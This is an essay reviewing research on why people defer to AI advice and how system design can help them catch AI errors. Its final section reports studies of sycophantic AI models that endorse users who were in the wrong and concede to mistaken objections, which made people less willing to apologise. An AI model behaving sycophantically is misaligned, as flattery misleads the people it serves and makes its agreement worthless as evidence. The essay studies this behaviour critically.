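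### Why AI out-argued expert debaters

There is much stronger evidence on political questions that what a machine says can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

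Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points and the AI by about 13. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI had been sending 294-word messages almost instantly, while debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers then limited it to about the debaters' writing speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely correlated with their persuasiveness.

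Slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show that the claims alone made the difference. The slower AI also seemed more human, which might have made people less impressed by it. But once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI or a human made no reliable difference. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from the claims it supplied, not from any special standing that machines have.

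A person who changes her mind after weighing an argument has not deferred in the ordinary sense, because she has used her own judgement. But these conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, which is too short to check 37 facts, so participants had to take most of the claims on trust. They were also almost unable to detect falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants judged the argument for themselves but largely deferred on the facts in it. The accuracy and effort accounts both apply, since people accept facts from a source that seems well informed and rarely verify them.

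The AI also affected how much people gave to charity. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to professional canvassers, who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity, raised them by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the political experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

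### Random advice about drone strikes

People can also defer to a machine that has no rank and gives no reasons. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images one after another, for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with their first answers at random.

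| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Holbrook and colleagues asked whether this was deference to authority or belief in the robot's competence. People who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. The robot's appearance and manner made little difference. Participants changed 65.1% of answers when a machine showed its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. The results favour belief in the robot's competence as the explanation, although participants rated the robot after the task and may have called it intelligent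 to justify their choices.

Part of the participants' mistake was to trust themselves too little in comparison with a useless model. In the first experiment, people who switched had rated their confidence in their first answer at 49 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. Someone who thinks she is guessing loses nothing by accepting another opinion. But first answers were right 72% of the time, which participants couldn't learn because they received no feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasters made the opposite mistake, trusting themselves too much in comparison with a good model.

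They did have some ability to discriminate. If their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, the figures from the first experiment imply that people abandoned about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. (The same calculation for the second experiment gives 62% and 70%. This conflicts with the researchers' report that people there also gave up right answers less readily, so at least one of the published figures may be wrong.)

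The experiment shows how readily people give up an answer they feel unsure of. Because the stakes were imaginary and the task did not resemble real military work, it does not show how often a trained drone operator would do so.

### Varying rank, pressure and reasons separately

Krügel and colleagues came closest to the experiment needed to answer this question, because they independently varied the adviser's identity and whether the advice included an argument. But their dilemma had no correct answer, and they did not vary how hard it was to disagree.

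A better experiment could use loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already know. Each participant would judge an application, see a program's verdict and judge again. Everyone would see the same record, showing that the program is right 75% of the time. The researchers would then vary three things at random:

- **Rank:** the bank has made the program its official standard, or is merely trying it out.
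- **Pressure:** participants must tell the program that they disagree, and it objects, or they enter their decision on a separate page that it doesn't see.
- **Reasons:** the program gives a reason based on the application, or only its verdict.

If people obey machines, they should follow the official program more often, even on the separate page. If they conform because of normative pressure, they should agree more when they have to face the program's objections, but not when they can disagree unnoticed. If reasons persuade them, giving reasons should increase agreement in both settings. The researchers could also ask people to judge the same applications again a week later, without the program. Those who had only obeyed or conformed should tend to return to their first answers, while those the program had persuaded should more often keep the new ones.

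A third version of the advice could include an explanation of the same length that is irrelevant to the application. If people follow this version as often as the one with a real reason, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

If each of the three features has two versions and each person makes one decision, about 770 participants would be enough to detect whether any one feature raises agreement from 50% to 60%, because every participant counts in all three comparisons. Detecting whether one feature changes the effect of another by 10 percentage points would take about four times as many participants. Such interactions matter in practice because a program's official status may have little effect on people who can quietly ignore the program but a large effect on people who have to argue with it.

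## Whether feeling close to a machine makes people follow it

If engaged followership applies to machines as well as to Milgram's experimenter, people should follow a chatbot more when it seems to be on their side, even if they know it is no more accurate than another chatbot. Few experiments have tested this directly. Most studies have instead asked people how close they feel to a machine or made the machine seem more human, and neither is quite the same as identifying with it.

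### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people obey a machine when they gain nothing by it. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, they gave 977 Americans a rule that cost money to follow. Each participant saw 20 coins on a screen, worth 10 cents apiece. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a "Stop" button and kept the rest, so stopping immediately earned $2. The rule was to wait until a minus sign changed to a plus. This took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost $1.20, although participants didn't know beforehand how long they would have to wait. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and hurt nobody.

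About half the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule. The others read that it had been chosen by another user of Prolific, the website they had used to join the study. Both statements had some basis. The researchers had asked 291 people whether they would impose the rule, and 28% said yes. They had also asked ChatGPT 100 times and got a yes 45 times.

The source of the rule made almost no difference. When ChatGPT had chosen it, 64.3% of participants followed it, compared with 63.9% when a person had. The researchers' statistical test also ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points. (The resemblance to Milgram's 65% is a coincidence.)

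Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to another user. They rated closeness by sliding two circles together on a scale from 1 to 11, and the averages were 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for the other user. If closeness were a major reason for following rules, noticeably fewer people should have followed ChatGPT's rule than the other user's.

Many participants may have followed the rule simply because it was a rule. More than a third said they would comply no matter how few other people disapproved of breaking it. Or, as in the robot experiments, they may have been obeying the researchers. An earlier experiment by the same group fits both explanations, because compliance was about the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a stranger, or a supporter or opponent of the participant's own political party. The identification account predicts that people will follow their own side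 more, so this result is some evidence against it.

### What felt closeness predicted

Suri and colleagues also split each group at the median and compared the half who felt closer to the source of their rule with the half who felt more distant.

| | ChatGPT's rule, closer half | ChatGPT's rule, distant half | Person's rule, closer half | Person's rule, distant half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 66.8% | 61.7% | 65.7% | 62.0% |
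| Would follow it if 0–20% of others disapproved of breaking it | 50.8% | 37.0% | 50.2% | 38.4% |
| Would follow it if 81–100% disapproved | 81.6% | 66.3% | 86.1% | 73.1% |
| Average guess at how many others followed it | 73.5% | 63.0% | 70.8% | 62.8% |

People who felt closer expected more of the other participants to follow the rule and disapproved more of breaking it. They were also more willing to comply, however much others disapproved. This was true whether the rule came from ChatGPT or a person. Participants had a reason to answer carefully because their answers could determine their bonus.

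In the coin task, the half of participants who felt closer complied only four or five percentage points more often, which could be due to chance. With about 245 people in each half, the comparison could reliably detect only a gap of about 12 points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. In the group's earlier experiment, people who felt closer to whoever set the rule did comply more.

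The half of participants who felt closer to ChatGPT were more willing to follow its rule at every level of disapproval. But as disapproval rose from the lowest level to the highest, willingness rose by similar amounts in both groups, 31 points in the closer half and 29 in the distant half. The table therefore doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that people who feel closer respond more strongly to what others think.

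The main limitation is that the researchers, like Le and Caspar, measured closeness after the task and did not vary it experimentally, so their results can't show whether closeness causes compliance. Agreeableness could explain both, or complying could have made people feel closer.

### Warm and humanlike advisers

Several researchers have made machines more relatable, with conflicting results. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answers and could then change their own. They rated humanlike agents more favourably, but the more humanlike they found the AI, the less they changed their answers. Scott-Sharoni had expected them to listen to an AI they liked. Perhaps people expect a machine to be good at trivia but expect a humanlike one to make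 human mistakes.

In a quiz experiment, Schreuter found that participants changed their answers more often when the assistant advising them had a human voice than when it communicated by text. This may not be because they felt closer to it, since a spoken suggestion may be harder to ignore than a written one.

Humanlike chatbots can also affect people's beliefs about social groups. *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Increase Belief In a Sexist Stereotype Among Conservative Women* (Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in two experiments with 2,065 people. The effect was statistically mediated by how humanlike and trustworthy the chatbot seemed. If "trustworthy" meant "likely to be right", the accuracy account explains the result as well as identification does.

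None of these studies separates the effect of a machine seeming human from the effect of it seeming to be on the user's side. A bachelor's thesis by Oleksa (2026), *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, was designed to do so. Its 108 participants gave their views on four moral dilemmas and received advice from a chatbot. The chatbot was neutral with some participants, expressed care to others, and with the rest treated the dilemma as something "we" were working through together. The weight participants gave the advice did not differ reliably between the three versions, but they barely noticed the differences in tone, so the experiment was a very weak test of whether tone matters. Participants who were unsure of their first answers followed the caring chatbot more than the neutral one. This is worth testing again, because it came from an exploratory analysis of a small sample and could easily be due to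 chance.

People can also treat a machine as an outsider. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports that human teams adopted the least of an AI's language when it was unhelpful and sounded robotic, and their pronouns suggested that they had also grown closer to one another. An unhelpful AI that sounded human seemed to weaken the team's cohesion, perhaps because members found it harder to exclude. The study shows that a machine's voice can affect whether people treat it as part of their group, but adopting a machine's vocabulary is very different from following its advice.

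### Advisers with the wrong politics

Political parties allow a stronger test because people have real loyalties to them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change their minds in a short conversation.

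Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. Others also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, who runs the company that makes ChatGPT, and saw a photograph of him with a leader of that party. The information was all true, but the researchers selected it to make him look like an opponent.

| What participants read first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0–4) |
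|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT leans toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 |

The stronger warning cut ChatGPT's influence by 28%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect, so specifying the direction of the bias mattered. People who read the stronger warning also wrote more and argued more, as they might if they were defending their side.

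But someone who thinks a source is slanted against her views also has a reason to think it less accurate, and from a general warning she can't know which way to correct for the bias. The warnings were not detectably more effective among strong partisans or people who most disliked the other party, although the identification account suggests they should have been. ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its influence even when people were strongly encouraged to see it as an opponent.

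An AI can also influence people who don't share its political leaning. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports that Democrats who used a conservative-leaning model became more supportive of conservative positions than Democrats who used a neutral one. About 81% of participants' first questions were to find out what the topic was, so many participants probably had no firm opinion on it.

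### Moral advice from an AI supervisor

A supervisor has influence that a friendly chatbot lacks, because employees care what the supervisor thinks of them. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments in which people imagined working under a human manager or an algorithm. The supervisor recommended a good deed, such as giving 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to earthquake relief. In most experiments, participants gave the algorithm's recommendation less weight than the human's.

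The researchers suspected that people worry less about an algorithm's opinion of them than about a person's. In one experiment with 272 participants, they told some that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, and told the others that it would evaluate only their job performance. The average weight of advice was 0.61 when the supervisor would judge the donation and 0.26 when it would not. Participants followed the human more than the algorithm only when they expected the donation to be judged, with weights of 0.72 for the human and 0.50 for the algorithm.

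This is good evidence that fear of judgement makes people comply, and it fits the situational account better than the identification account. It also fits the question from the participant in the Russian conformity experiment who asked what an AI was going to do to him. But fear of judgement explains only part of the human advantage. In another of the experiments, with 250 people, it accounted for about 0.04 of a gap of 0.35.

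In the last experiment, some participants met an AI supervisor called Archie, which greeted them in the first person, while others read a third-person description of an algorithm called CyBer. Participants gave Archie's advice a weight of 0.62 and CyBer's 0.42, compared with 0.72 for a human. The more humanlike machine had more influence, whereas in Scott-Sharoni's trivia experiment it seemed to have less. The tasks may explain the difference, since a human manner doesn't improve anyone's trivia knowledge but may make a supervisor seem more capable of disapproving. This is only a guess, because Xu and colleagues don't report measuring fear of judgement in this experiment.

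All six experiments measured intentions. Archie and CyBer both recommended volunteering 416 hours a year, or eight hours a week, which is much easier to promise in a questionnaire than to do.

### Attachment and authority in conversations with Claude

People who talk to a chatbot for months may come to feel much closer to it than anyone does in a short experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations.

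The ratings covered several signs that a conversation might lead someone to false beliefs or to choices at odds with her own values. Two are relevant here. Authority projection means treating the AI as an authority with better judgement than one's own, and attachment means forming an emotional bond with it. The examples in the table come from the rating instructions.

| Level | Authority projection | Attachment |
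|---|---|---|
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | Enjoys the routine but stays independent |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | "you understand me better than anyone" |
| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | "I don't know who I am without you" |

Anthropic estimates that severe authority projection occurred in about one conversation in 3,900 and severe attachment in about one in 1,200, or roughly 385 and 1,250 of the conversations in the study. The most common form of authority projection was treating Claude as an expert or mentor. People who were attached to Claude often used it as a substitute for a therapist or as a romantic partner.

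The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. For example, some users sent a relative or partner a message that Claude had written, then came back and said "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Among conversations that already looked at least moderately risky, such signs were more common when authority projection or attachment was more severe. These two risk factors were more strongly associated with signs of harm than the other two studied, dependence on the AI and personal vulnerability.

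### Why the association with harm is hard to interpret

People who revere or love Claude may follow it to their own harm for other reasons. Someone in a crisis might become attached to a chatbot and also make decisions she regrets, even if her attachment didn't affect them.

The researchers could also have missed some harm, because they could detect it only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone attached to Claude is presumably more likely to come back and describe how the message was received. If someone asked for a message, regretted sending it and closed the window, the researchers would not know. Attachment could therefore be associated with detected harm even if it were unrelated to harm overall.

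The ratings of attachment, authority and harm also came from the same text. If a user wrote "I did it because you know better than me, and I wish I hadn't", that sentence could raise the ratings for both authority projection and harm.

The ratings are rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale that starts at "none". A rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe authority projection was also about twice as common as moderate, which is odd if the levels describe a single scale. In some of the flagged conversations the roles were reversed, and users made Claude call them "Master".

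Many of these users may not have been deferring, since false beliefs most often came from sycophancy, in which the chatbot endorsed what the user already thought. The study also did not record how often attached users rejected Claude's advice, or whether the advice they followed was right, so it can't show whether attachment makes people worse at telling good advice from bad. Anthropic suggests interviews and randomized trials as next steps. Researchers could give some people a warm chatbot and others a neutral one for a month, then compare how many wrong answers each group accepted.

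### The machine, its maker and its purpose

A nurse who uses a program that recommends drug doses might feel close to the program itself, as if it were a colleague. She might identify with the hospital that bought it or the company that made it, or she might care about its purpose, such as preventing overdoses. Engaged followership is mainly about shared purposes, but most of the research on machines concerns people's feelings about the machine itself.

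There is much less evidence about whether identifying with the people behind a machine makes people follow it. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest to testing identification with a machine's maker, and found that adding Altman's politics to the warning made no reliable difference. None of the experiments above varied whether people identified with the employer that introduced a machine, or varied the machine's purpose while holding its accuracy constant.

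A person's loyalties can also change with the situation. *Socially-Minded Intelligence* (2024) treats belonging to the same group and having the same goals as separate, and argues that both depend on which of a person's identities is most prominent at the time. A nurse might see the program as part of her team when she is thinking of herself as a hospital employee, but as the hospital's attempt to control her when she is thinking of herself as the patient's advocate.

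The missing experiment would vary both the program's stated purpose, as in the benefits-office test suggested earlier, and its manner. Some nurses would hear that the program was meant to prevent overdoses, and others that it was meant to save money. Half of each group would use a friendly, humanlike version and half a plain one, and both versions would make some wrong recommendations. Comparing the groups would show whether sharing the program's aim or feeling close to it affects how often nurses follow it.

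The researchers would also have to check that neither change made the program seem more accurate. They can change its manner without this effect, because Tsuchiya and Baba made AI advisers seem more humanlike and participants did not rate them as more competent. But some participants felt no rapport with the humanlike version, and one complained that it "didn't seem to cooperate with me".

The wrong recommendations would be the most informative. If the program recommended a dangerously high dose, a nurse who felt loyal to it might hesitate to contradict it, while a nurse who cared about preventing overdoses would have a strong reason to overrule it if she noticed the error.

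## How an AI system can help people notice when it is wrong

Suppose a dosing program recommends ten times the right amount of a drug. Whether the nurse catches the error depends on her, but also on how the program presents the dose and what happens if she objects. Each explanation of deference suggests a different change to the program.

| Explanation | Change to the program |
|---|---|
| Obedience | Word the dose as a suggestion instead of an instruction |
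| Identification | Present catching the program's errors as part of the shared job of protecting patients |
| Situation | Make "Ask a pharmacist" as prominent as "Continue" |
| Accuracy | Show how often the program is right about patients like this one |
| Effort | Ask the nurse for her own dose first, or question her about the case |

Most of the direct evidence concerns the last two changes. The evidence for the first three comes mainly from experiments with other aims.

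### Wording, shared purpose and a chance to stop

Less commanding language could make people follow wrong recommendations more often. In Haslam, Reicher and Birney's online experiment, people given the order quit earlier on average than those given the appeal to the experiment. Saunderson and Nejat's participants took more advice from a robot presented as a peer than from one presented as an authority. If people resist gentler wording less, a nurse may accept more of the program's dose recommendations, both right and wrong. A test of wording should therefore include some wrong doses and count how many nurses reject them.

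Making criticism part of the shared task has a similar problem. A hospital could tell nurses that the program exists to prevent overdoses and that they help by catching the ones it misses. A nurse who cares about that goal would have a reason to speak up. But she would also learn that the program serves a good cause, which should make her more likely to follow its advice if the identification account is right. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some nurses only the statement of purpose and others both the statement and the invitation to criticise.

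A clear chance to stop removes one obstacle to disagreeing, but the nurse also needs a reason to think this dose is wrong, even though the last fifty were correct.

### More agreement without better judgement

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues shows that a design can seem to succeed without giving people such a reason. Adding separate verdicts and written explanations to the AI's overall verdict raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 66.9%. The share was 63.1% with only separate verdicts added and 63.9% with only an explanation of the overall verdict added.

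For a choice between two options, the share of correct decisions depends on three numbers. Let a be the AI's accuracy, F the share of its right advice that people follow, and W the share of its wrong advice that they follow. Then

share correct = a × F + (1 − a) × (1 − W)

The AI was right on 75% of the listings, so the plainest version gives 61.8% (0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438) and the richest gives 66.9% (0.75 × 0.774 + 0.25 × 0.354).

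Participants agreed with the AI on 64.9% of listings in the plainest version and 74.1% in the richest. If agreement had risen by the same 9.2 points for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have risen by 9.2 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 4.6 points, which is nearly all of the actual 5.1-point gain.

A gain of this kind disappears when the AI is less accurate. Suppose the AI was right about only 25% of cars of some unusual type, and people followed its right and wrong advice as often as before. The richer version would then reduce correct decisions from 49.8% to 45.9%. The screen would look just as convincing, so the buyer would have no warning.

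If participants had always followed the AI, they would have scored 75% on the experiment's listings, more than they scored with any version, but there would then be little reason to involve them. People can do better than the AI only if it is wrong in most of the cases where they overrule it. Participants overruled it on 30.5% of listings, and it was right on about two-thirds of those. If people using the plainest version had rejected the same share of wrong advice as they did, but only 10% of right advice, they would have scored about 78%.

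The separate verdicts were supposed to help people notice a mistake, because a conflict between them might have alerted people to it. Mishra and colleagues compared listings where the two verdicts agreed with listings where they conflicted.

| | Agreed, not shown | Agreed, shown | Conflicted, not shown | Conflicted, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the overall verdict when it was right | 70.8% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
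| Followed the overall verdict when it was wrong | 62.5% | 75.0% | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Visible agreement made people follow the AI more, especially when it was wrong. Visible conflict changed almost nothing.

Participants had reason to find agreement reassuring, since two sources that agree are usually more likely to be right. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice, and the researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its verdicts agreed or not. The experiment therefore can't show how well people would do with a system whose internal conflicts predicted errors, particularly if they could learn this from feedback.

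Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. The explanation seems essential, because their participants saw conflicts but did not use them.

### Sources, explanations and visible contradictions

People can judge an answer better if they have evidence about the question itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Participants didn't know that Theta was right on half of them. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

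The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. The last row of the table averages accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
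| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Even so, people with sources scored only slightly above the 50% they would have scored by always following Theta.

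One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong and gave sources, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they tended to contradict Theta's wrong answers. A source that repeated the mistake would falsely reassure people. Links can also reassure people who don't open them. On questions that Theta got wrong, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

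Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still followed 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This is weak evidence that contradictions help people notice errors, because only three questions had them and the researchers had not planned them.

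An AI system could show users when it contradicts itself. For example, it could answer a question several times and point out where the answers differ. The used-car result suggests that it should also explain why the differences matter.

The effort account can explain why sources helped more than explanations did. A good source makes an answer easier to check, whereas a fluent explanation may only make checking seem unnecessary. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier experiments, with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone.

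### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Designers can also try to make people more careful by warning them or by making advice harder to use. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three such methods in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

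A quarter of participants saw ordinary advice. Another quarter saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw highlighting on words that the model had given a low probability. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

The LSAT results in the table cover only the cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

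| | Ordinary advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice that would help | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed advice that would not help | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

The disclaimer did best, significantly improving the ratio of the first row to the second (p = 0.04). But this was the only significant result among the 12 such comparisons Bo and colleagues made across the two tasks, so it could easily be due to chance. They warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

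In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) report that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not affect whether medical students followed the chatbot's diagnoses.

The other two methods made people reject more advice, both helpful and unhelpful. This is useful when advice is often bad, and half of the LSAT advice in this experiment was wrong. Suppose instead that the advice would help in 75 of 100 disagreements, and that highlighting had the same effect. People would miss about ten improvements (14% of 75) and avoid only four or five changes that would not have helped (18% of 25). The measured drop in following helpful advice could be due to chance, but a designer shouldn't assume that highlighting has no such effect.

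Leaving out the answer had a clearer drawback in the jar task, where people had to do the last step of a calculation to find the recommended number. The share who moved at all toward a helpful estimate fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who moved toward an unhelpful one fell from 85% to 57%. Some people apparently decided that using the advice was not worth the effort of the calculation. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first answer.

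Friction alone can do harm, because it makes good advice as hard to use as bad advice. A nurse who has to dismiss three warnings may go back to guessing the dose. Friction works best when it appears mainly where the program is likely to be wrong, which requires some way to predict its errors.

### Confidence that separates good advice from bad

People can't tell from a program's overall record which of its recommendations to reject. For that, they need a calibrated confidence level for each recommendation. A program is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the answers to which it assigns a 90% probability.

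Suppose a program judges 100 car prices and gets 75 right. It marks 60 of its answers as confident, and 54 of these (90%) are right. Of the 40 it marks as doubtful, 21 are right. A buyer who is right 65% of the time on her own could follow the confident answers and use her own judgement for the rest. She would get 80 right (54 + 26), more than she or the program would alone. The gain would be smaller if she were also less accurate on the cars the program marks as doubtful.

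Showing people how uncertain an AI system is has had mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, it had no effect on how well people told good advice from bad. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues used may have failed because it marked how predictable each word was, and a correct claim can contain unpredictable words when there are several ways to phrase it. Mishra and colleagues cite other experiments in which people were better at telling good advice from bad after learning how likely a particular answer was to be correct.

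People may find it easier to use a description of where a system goes wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which people became better at catching an AI's errors in three subject areas after receiving short descriptions of the kinds of cases it tended to get wrong. A dosing program could display a note that it often overestimates doses for patients with kidney disease. The nurse would then know when to check and what to look for, and could accept routine recommendations more quickly. But such a description covers only errors that somebody has already found.

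### Answering first and hearing the other side

If people defer because an answer is already in front of them, a system could withhold its answer until they have committed to their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a program so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. According to *AI Watchdog*, forcing has reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations have. But three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations in an experiment where 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. The forcing was especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help most.

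Answering before seeing the advice does not guarantee independence either. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered first, yet those who saw ordinary advice still switched to 56% of the suggested LSAT answers that would not help them. Answering first may still have reduced over-reliance, but the experiment could not test this because it had no group that saw the advice straight away.

In open-ended work such as writing, a first answer is harder to compare with the result. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) showed four students how much of the AI's text they had reused in their writing. The display seemed to make the students more aware of their borrowing, but the trial was too small to show whether they wrote or judged any better.

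Questioning the system can also help users, but it rarely did in interviews that preceded the Theta experiment. In those interviews, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again with suggested challenges such as "I think you are wrong. Try again". They changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. In one of the three, ChatGPT stayed wrong, but the person found the right answer after several rounds of questioning.

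A system could argue against its own recommendation, or ask a second AI to do so. The evidence on second opinions conflicts. Raees and Papangelis list them among the methods that helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, while Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a dissenting second opinion reduced reliance whether or not the first AI was right. The effect may depend on whether people ask for the second opinion. Someone who asks already has a doubt, but someone who gets one with every answer may just become more suspicious of all the answers.

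Arguing against an AI system's answer helps people only if they find the argument less convincing when the answer is right. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments suggest that this is a lot to expect of people who can't check the facts. A skilled argument against a correct dose could frighten a nurse out of giving it.

Specific questions seem safer. The program could ask, "Has the patient's weight changed since Monday?" The answer would reveal an error if the weight on file was out of date, and otherwise the recommendation would stand. Mishra and colleagues describe a related experiment in which people and an AI gave separate opinions on each aspect of a decision and then discussed where they differed. People were better at telling good advice from bad this way than with conventional explanations.

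In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, methods of all kinds improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong in seven, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six. Because the results are so mixed, a hospital should test a design on its own staff, with some wrong recommendations included, before relying on it.

### Systems that agree too much

So far, the person has had to question the machine's view. Often, though, a person gives a chatbot her own view and the chatbot agrees with it. If a system backs down whenever a user objects, its agreement is very weak evidence that the user is right, even though the system may seem easy to challenge.

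Suppose half of a user's objections to an AI system's advice are correct. If the system concedes to 80% of her correct objections and 20% of her mistaken ones, she is right in 80% of the cases where it concedes. A sycophantic system concedes to 90% of both kinds, so she is right in only half of the cases where it concedes, and its concessions give her no evidence about whether an objection was correct. Inviting users to challenge a system is useful only if it can maintain its answer when they are wrong.

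Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where the forum had decided that the poster was. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Newer models may behave differently.

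The researchers then tested how such agreement affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a response that either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the forum. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI (scale of 1–7) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
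|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Both experiments compared one AI with another, so they can't show how much of the difference came from one AI's flattery and how much from the other's criticism. In the second experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments show that the AI's stance matters a good deal, even when people have far more information about the situation than the AI has.

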